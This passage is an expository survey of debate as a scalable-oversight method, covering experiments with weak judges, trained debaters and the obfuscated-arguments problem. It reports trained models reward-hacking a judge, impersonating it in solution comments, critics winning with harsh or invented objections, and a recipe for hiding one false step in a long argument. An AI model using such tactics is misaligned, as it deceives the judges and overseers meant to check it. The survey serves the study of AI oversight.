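Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version that stays finite when a probability is zero. It simplifies to 2(p_T − p_F), which would give 0.4 for the consultancy above and 1.2 for the debate. On grade-school mathematics problems, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge alone scored 1.24, and the four versions of consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. The number of turns did not significantly change debate's score. Debate's lead over the unaided judge was small, as was its lead over the frozen judge's average opinion in the image game.

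The score is related to selection accuracy in the image game, since an adviser who wants to win will tell the truth only when p_T is larger than p_F. But selection accuracy is how often that happens, while an average score difference can hide the exceptions. If truth has an advantage of 0.4 on nine questions and a disadvantage of 1 on the tenth, the average is 0.26, but an adviser who wants to win will still lie on the tenth. The 2019 team objected to average win rates for the same reason. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that later work should also look at the worst cases.

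### A critic that is free to agree

The best evidence on when a critic helps a weak judge comes from a 2026 study of code, logic and mathematics. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* covers code and logic, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds mathematics.

A strong model, the proposer, wrote its own solution to a problem. A copy of the proposer, the critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. In a full debate, the two also exchanged rebuttals. A weaker judge saw the problem and the solution and decided whether the solution was right. Neither debater was forced to lie, and there was no information gap between the debaters and the judge, so neither factor could explain a win for debate.

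When most solutions are right, a judge that approves everything looks better on accuracy than it should. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for right solutions and another for wrong ones. The F1 score for right solutions is 2a / (2a + b + c), where a is the number of right solutions the judge approved, b the number of wrong solutions it approved and c the number of right solutions it rejected. A matching formula gives the score for wrong solutions. If 60.8% of the solutions are right and the judge approves them all, its accuracy is 60.8%, but its F1 scores are 0.756 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, giving a macro-F1 of 0.378.

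| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | With self-defence (consultancy) | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
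| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as gains over consultancy. These gains are a little less impressive beside the first column, where the judge sees only the bare solution. With gpt-oss on mathematics, debate beats consultancy by 6 points but does no better than the bare solution. Consultancy did badly there because the consultant, in defending its own answers, persuaded the judge to approve wrong ones. Debate clearly beats the bare solution in only four rows, and in one it is 5 points behind.

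A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 rewards a judge for balancing approvals and rejections, and that a critic who may agree is a scaffolded grader, not an opponent. Elasky and colleagues answered the first point with plain accuracy. With the larger Qwen models, debate still beat consultancy by about 11 points on logic and 7.6 on code, but by only 2.5 on mathematics. They accepted that their critic isn't adversarial. The size of the effect also depends on how the judge's prompt is worded. On code, a simpler prompt cut the larger Qwen models' macro-F1 gain from 14.0 points to 7.3.

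In the code and logic tests, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues give one example where debate helped and one where it didn't. In the case where it helped, the problem asked for a tree (a branching diagram) with n points, where the sizes of all its subtrees add up to s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program checked only that s was at least n. Without criticism, the judge approved the program. When the critic pointed out the mistake, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, where the smallest possible total is 5, and rejected the program.

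In the other example, the critic correctly said that a program failed when n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly wrote in a table of checks that the program had a special rule for n = 0, and dismissed the objection with high confidence. The researchers also reviewed correct verdicts from this judge. It had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of those cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

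The successful case resembles the games with hidden strings, where an opponent who knows the answer directs the judge to the one letter that matters. Success also depends on the judge checking that letter. Even good judges seem to rely heavily on the critic. For the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall (roughly the share of solutions it labelled correctly) was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong.

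Rebuttals made almost no difference. On the code and logic pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them 94% to 99% of the time. The image games also suggested that long exchanges make little difference. But these critics, unlike critics trained to win, had no reason to mislead anyone.

### Training the debaters

Two experiments in 2026 trained language models to play the debate game. Both used mathematics problems so that the researchers could check the answers, but kept the correct answers out of the debate training. One model played both proposer and critic. The proposer's reward depended on a frozen, weaker judge approving its solution, and the critic's on the judge rejecting it.

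Wells and colleagues used a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters for the players and a Llama model with 8 billion for the judge. For comparison, they trained a proposer with no critic, which they expected to do worst, and one rewarded directly for correct answers, which they expected to do best. The proposers trained by debate performed between the two. This result came from a single random seed, and they had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the version without a critic. When they used the Qwen model itself as the judge, the methods no longer clearly differed.

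The judge, meanwhile, got much worse. In the longer version of the debate, where the critic spoke again after the proposer answered its critique, the Llama judge began rejecting more and more correct solutions after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found a mistake. Sometimes it called a solution correct in its first turn, then attacked it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

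Proposals could still improve under such a judge because the training method compares each proposal with others for the same question. Suppose half of the proposals are right, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. A right proposal then scores 15 points above average. Later, after the critic has learned to push the judge toward rejection, the judge accepts only 20% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. A right proposal still scores 7.5 points above average. The training signal is half as strong but still favors right proposals, and it would disappear only if the judge accepted right and wrong proposals at the same rate.

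With the same invented numbers, judge accuracy can fall sharply at the same time. If nine proposals in ten are correct, it drops from 85% to 27.5%, because the judge is now wrong about most of the correct ones.

The image game showed a less extreme form of this split between selection accuracy and judge accuracy. There too, a pure critic could lower the judge's confidence in a true claim without making the claim less attractive to the first debater. Wells and colleagues attribute the bad verdicts to the critic having no reason to be honest and speaking last. These verdicts may be tolerable if only the proposer's answers matter after training, but not if people also want to use the judge or the critic.

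*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a larger experiment at Google DeepMind, with harder problems and a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as both players. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

Without a critic, the proposer learned to exploit the judge, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. Its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. It began to impersonate the judge in comments within its solutions, and by 30% of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

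With a critic, the proposer's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the difference. The researchers attach more importance to the fact that accuracy then stayed near its peak in debate but fell without a critic. This matters because a developer with no answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

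This is good support for the image game's finding that an opponent protects a frozen judge from a strong player. In the image game, a developer also lost almost nothing by keeping the adviser weak, but that does not hold for mathematics. The mathematics model had something to learn, and its answers improved for a while even without a critic, so keeping it weak would have prevented that improvement.

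The critic in this experiment was not inherently more honest than the one that bullied the Llama judge. The researchers told it to confirm correct solutions in some runs and to attack in others, but it ended up with the same nitpicking style in both. In early trials without a length limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers had to limit it to between 50 and 150 words. They think a critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it. When they weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution.

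So the two experiments disagree less than their headline results suggest. The DeepMind researchers think Wells and colleagues' problems were too easy for the model, which forced the team to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text). The word limit on the critic and the more capable judge could explain just as much of the difference. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

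The DeepMind team also trained critics using the correct answers. A critic that only had to say whether a solution was right learned to do so accurately, but one that had to convince the judge of the truth improved slowly. This difficulty doesn't arise in the image game, because a perfect player knows exactly which patches will influence the judge.

### How good the critic has to be

In the image game, a stronger opponent made the first debater's answers only slightly more accurate. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found something similar with language models in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). The paper's method, which is close to the image game's, builds a tree of possible debates and works backwards from a frozen judge's scores.

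For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique, at a cost of about $500. The researchers then made a player stronger by letting it draw n options at random and keep the best. If there are N options and r is an option's rank, counting up from the worst, the player chooses it with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that none of the n draws is better than the option, and the second is the chance that all of them are worse. With 50 options and 10 draws, the best option has an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% under random choice. No option can become more than n times as likely as it is under random choice, so this method limits a player in much the same way as a quantilizer does.

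On programming problems, a stronger proposer with no critic won more often but was right less often. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Making the critic stronger as well had no measurable effect on code, logic puzzles or formal mathematical proofs. The main tests covered only 28 questions, and the estimates became noisier as the critic got stronger, so the tests could have missed a small benefit.

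The DeepMind team concluded the opposite, that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer, because in its preliminary runs debate against a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic. Both results could be right, since a proposer that trains for thousands of debates has more chance to discover a fixed critic's weaknesses than one that picks the best of 10 or 20 solutions. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic may start to matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit the ordinary one. However, DeepMind's frozen critics were separate models, so some of them may have been worse critics. A fair test would freeze one copy of the critic at the start, train another, and run both for equally long.

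Extra turns also have mixed effects. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, a rebuttal raised accuracy on code and logic puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. In DeepMind's tests, a rebuttal helped only when the judge was weak. Together with the null result of Elasky and colleagues, these findings suggest that a rebuttal is useful when the judge can't deal with the critique on its own. That never happens in the image game, because a patch needs no rebuttal.

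### When the judge learns too

All of these results come from frozen judges. In the image game, debate lost its advantage over a single adviser once the judge had trained on the players' evidence. Very few language experiments have tested whether the same happens.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, come closest. They compared several protocols on a toy problem and a coding task. The toy problem was to decide whether two small networks of points and lines have the same structure. For the coding task, they took human-written programs and had a model insert a subtle bug into half of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o argued about whether a program was correct, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini judged. Both models were trained over eight rounds.

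Every protocol was somewhat more accurate than a judge trained alone. The largest gains, around 11%, came from a protocol in which the judge questions one adviser over several turns and from a related protocol with two advisers. Debate produced a smaller gain. This agrees with the results for trained judges in the image game.

Debate was handicapped by a judge that was reluctant to approve programs from the start. Training made the judge more reluctant, because it kept only the conversations that ended in a correct verdict. Hammond and Adam-Day fixed this by replacing some of the judge's verdicts with the right answer during training. They then had the judge assess each program ten times and counted the programs it got wrong every time. The fix reduced these failures under every protocol, and debate did particularly well. An opponent may therefore help a trained judge most with the cases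 it would otherwise never get right. Averages over all cases, like the ones in the image game, would largely hide this benefit.

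## Long arguments with a hidden flaw: a failure that pixel games cannot show

An honest debater can refute a lie only by finding what is wrong with it. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a liar can often prevent this by making a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution. They had found it in debates between people, many about physics.

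### How the problem came up

The debates continued OpenAI's work on physics puzzles from late 2019. Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that take little calculation but require a good grasp of the concepts. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. To find people who could reason well but didn't know the physics, Barnes and Christiano accepted only judges who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

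To stop liars from dodging questions, the team made both debaters break their answers into a few subclaims. An opponent could object to a subclaim, and the next round dealt only with that objection. This continued until the dispute was narrow enough to judge. The method works only if the honest debater knows which subclaim to attack.

Barnes played both the honest debater and the liar in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the liar could cite Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, and argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

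The honest debater can reply that some step in the liar's argument must be wrong, because the honest argument is sound. The liar can say the same about the honest argument, which may also be long and fail if a single step does. Two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano published had about 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument written out. On the claims the judge would have to settle, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points (100% against 96%).

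The evidence for the problem is informal. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying, but they didn't systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes later conceded, in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), that the honest debaters may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

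### One false step in a thousand

Suppose a liar's argument has 1,000 steps, its conclusion depends on every step, and one step is false. The table compares this with an argument whose conclusion fails only if at least 100 of its 1,000 steps are false.

| Steps checked at random | Chance of finding an error, 1 false step | Chance of finding an error, 100 false steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
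| 10 | 1% | 65% |
| 20 | 2% | 88% |
| 100 | 10% | over 99.9% |

If the judge initially thinks the fragile argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed, ten successful checks raise the probability that it is sound from 50% to only 50.3%. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help either. It takes about ten halvings to reach a single step, and an honest debater who must guess which half contains the flaw each time will reach the false step about once in 1,000 debates.

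Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that a debate can be trusted only if the argument is small enough for random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion holds despite a few flaws. They doubted that many important decisions could be justified either way.

They also gave a recipe for making fragile arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim X, the liar picks an unrelated statement B that nobody in the debate can settle, and asserts two things:

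- B implies X.
- If B implies X, then X is true.

Together these prove X. Since X is false, exactly one of them is false, the first if B is true and the second if B is false. The liar can defend each of them the same way, with a new statement in place of B. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 steps, one of which is false, and the liar has no more idea than anyone else which one.

### Why pixel games exclude the problem

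In the image games, both players see the whole picture, and they can try out pixels or patches on the judge before revealing any. A liar who calls a 5 a 6 never has to support this with a chain of further claims, so there is no long argument in which to hide a false step. The judge also reads each piece of evidence as soon as it is visible.

Limited search made the players in the 2018 game miss good moves, but it affected the liar as well as the honest player. Obfuscation requires a flawed argument to be easier to produce than its flaw is to find. Counting the letters in a hidden string by halves involves a longer argument, but the honest debater can count every part.

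### The prover and the estimator

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the opponent, now called the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, and doesn't have to find the flaw. The other player, the prover, must then show that one of these probabilities is wrong.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes, and the prover gets a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches its answer.
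2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. It also splits the claim under discussion into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. A program uses these probabilities to draw a value of true or false for each subclaim, then works out whether the original claim would be true.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim with higher stakes.
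6. At the last level, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

The prover's reward in each round is

stake · s · (m − p)

Here p is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim, and m is 1 if the draw in step 4, or the judge in step 6, makes the claim true, and 0 otherwise. The prover chooses s to be +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" or 0 for "about right". Suppose the estimator gave a claim a probability of 90%, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%. A prover who says "too high" gains 0.3 times the stake on average, and the estimator loses the same amount.

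Against the 1,000-step argument, the estimator can give the conclusion a probability of zero and each step a probability of 99.9%. These estimates are consistent if exactly one step is false. The prover then has to find a step where 99.9% is wrong. If it picks one at random and says "too low", it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other. A dishonest prover that doesn't know where the flaw is therefore gains nothing on average by hiding it.

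The paper proves that an estimator with not much more computing power than the prover can always play this well on average. The proof shows only that such an estimator exists, because constructing it requires the true answers and could not be done in practice. The bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so a long argument has to be split into only a few subclaims per round.

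### The stability condition

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's truth value with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ · ε.

Suppose a claim is true if most studies of a drug support it, and two thirds do. To overturn the majority, someone would have to discredit a sixth of all the studies. If they chose these at random from the supporting ones, the conclusion would certainly change, and each supporting study would have a 1/4 chance of being discredited, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 1,000 necessary steps, changing one step at random is enough to change the conclusion. Each step has a 1/1,000 chance of being changed, so ρ is 1,000. Arranging the chain in three levels of ten doesn't lower ρ, because it is 10 at each level and the three levels multiply to 1,000.

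Without stability, a dishonest estimator could reject a true conclusion while lowering its probability for each step by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the honest prover would have hardly any error to point out. The protocol therefore rejects fragile arguments even when they are correct. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem, and the July 2026 version fixes this.

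Barnes praised the mathematics but replied that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020, because it excludes any proof that needs every step to be right. A judge could always have stayed safe by rejecting suspicious arguments, and the hard part was accepting the honest ones that look the same. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence, but they leave open how often this happens in practice and whether a human judge could tell that the evidence is independent.

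### A first test with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover-estimator game. The models debated whether a given answer was correct, using multiple-choice questions from QuALITY about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. Instead of a human judge, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash checked the final claims several times and took a majority vote.

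Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per question. After every round, Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the verdicts. After every fifth round, they used reinforcement learning to raise the prover's reward.

Neither player clearly learned. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the errors in its probabilities kept fluctuating, though slightly less than in a run without training. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a debate by the three-billion-parameter models, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level.

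Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between incentives and training. A proof that honesty is the best strategy at equilibrium doesn't show that step-by-step adjustments to a neural network will reach that equilibrium. They also describe how the failures reinforce one another. Muddled subclaims lead to unreliable verdicts, the estimator learns little from those verdicts, and a poor estimator gives the prover no useful signal.

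This is plausible, especially since the theory only proves that a good estimator exists. But Guan and Hou also say that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale, which their experiment can't establish. The prover received only about 20 updates in 100 rounds, and the models were too weak to split a claim sensibly. Guan and Hou list small models and shallow debates among their limitations. They also planted no hidden flaws, so the experiment doesn't test whether the protocol stops obfuscation.

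### Picking subclaims at random

A 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues covers the same class of stable arguments but is simpler. Alice defends an answer and Bob challenges it:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If her answers don't imply the claim, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how fragile the argument is. If the result is above a fixed limit, ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with higher odds for those that matter more, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
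4. After d levels, the judge checks the last claim, and Alice wins if she answered it correctly.

Bob measures fragility by fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory that equals the ρ of the stability condition. He gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, while keeping the sum of all the weights as small as possible. This minimum sum is the fragility. He then picks one subclaim, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form one of those sets, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

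Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim that needs a majority. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, and the weights add up to a fragility of about 3.9. Checking one of the 66 at random exposes an error at least about 26% of the time. If Alice had said that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn it. The fragility would then be 50, and with a limit of 4 she would lose at once.

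With a limit of 4 and three levels, one debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/64, and 191 debates expose it with probability at least 95%. If every claim had 99 subclaims, there would be about 970,000 final claims to check. This guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. The prover-estimator guarantee against lies holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's.

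The theory assumes that the judge never makes a mistake, but when the debate is repeated, even rare mistakes become a problem. If a real judge wrongly rejected 1% of true final claims, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 191 debates about 85% of the time, so a single loss would prove very little.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgment is a black box, meaning that the players can ask it questions but can't see how it arrives at its answers. If a checker asks too few questions, there is always some set of decisive answers that it has probably not examined, and changing them would reverse the truth without the checker noticing. To be right with probability 1 − ε, it must ask at least

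(1 − 2ε) · ρᵈ

questions. For the chain of 1,000 steps, 90% reliability requires at least 800. This count includes the questions Bob asks to find the flaw, as well as the judge's. It is therefore compatible with the earlier proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that a judge needs to read very few bits, since in that game a debater already knows which step is wrong.

### A small game that would show the problem

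Irving wrote in 2025 that experiments since the original proposal had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". Barnes wants experiments with well-trained judges that test whether debate gives the right answer almost every time. Researchers need many questions to show that debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, which pushes them towards cheap and shallow ones. Debate failed in a different way in the recent mathematics experiments, where critics won with spurious objections.

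A small game could exhibit obfuscation if it had the following features:

- The argument has many steps, and one false step can overturn the conclusion.
- Both debaters know whether the conclusion is true, but neither can afford to search the whole argument.
- The judge can settle any single step.
- Sound arguments look the same as flawed ones, so a judge can't succeed by rejecting everything long.
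- The experimenter knows where the flaw is.

The logic recipe from 2020 could be turned into such a game. Alice claims that some hidden fact is true, and both debaters know whether it is. At each turn, she splits the current claim X into "B implies X" and "if B implies X, then X". A program decides whether B is true by a hidden coin toss. Bob picks one of the two statements, which becomes the next claim. After ten turns, the program shows the judge only whether the last statement is true.

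If Alice's original claim is true, all 1,024 possible last statements are true. If it is false, exactly one of them is false, and the coins determine which. If Bob can't see the coins, he exposes a false claim once in 1,024 games. If he can look at one coin per turn, he always exposes it, and if he can look at only five coins in the whole game, he exposes it once in 32 games. The experimenter could vary how hard the flaw is to find by changing how many coins Bob can look at. In a second version, each claim could depend on a majority of several subclaims, to test whether stable arguments help as much as the theory predicts.

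Barnes and colleagues described a counting game that is closer to the original problem than hiding coins is, because it limits what the debaters can work out rather than what they know. The debaters can count short intervals exactly but can only roughly estimate long ones. Both happen to know the true total. The liar claims slightly more and spreads the excess evenly over the two halves of the interval. The honest debater has to guess which half to challenge, and each guess leaves about half of the errors in the other half. By the time the interval is short enough to count, the liar's figure for it is probably correct.

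In either game, experimenters should record separately how often the judge accepts true claims and how often it accepts false ones. In the coin game, if Bob sees no coins, a judge who trusts every argument that passes its one check would accept all true claims and 99.9% of false ones.
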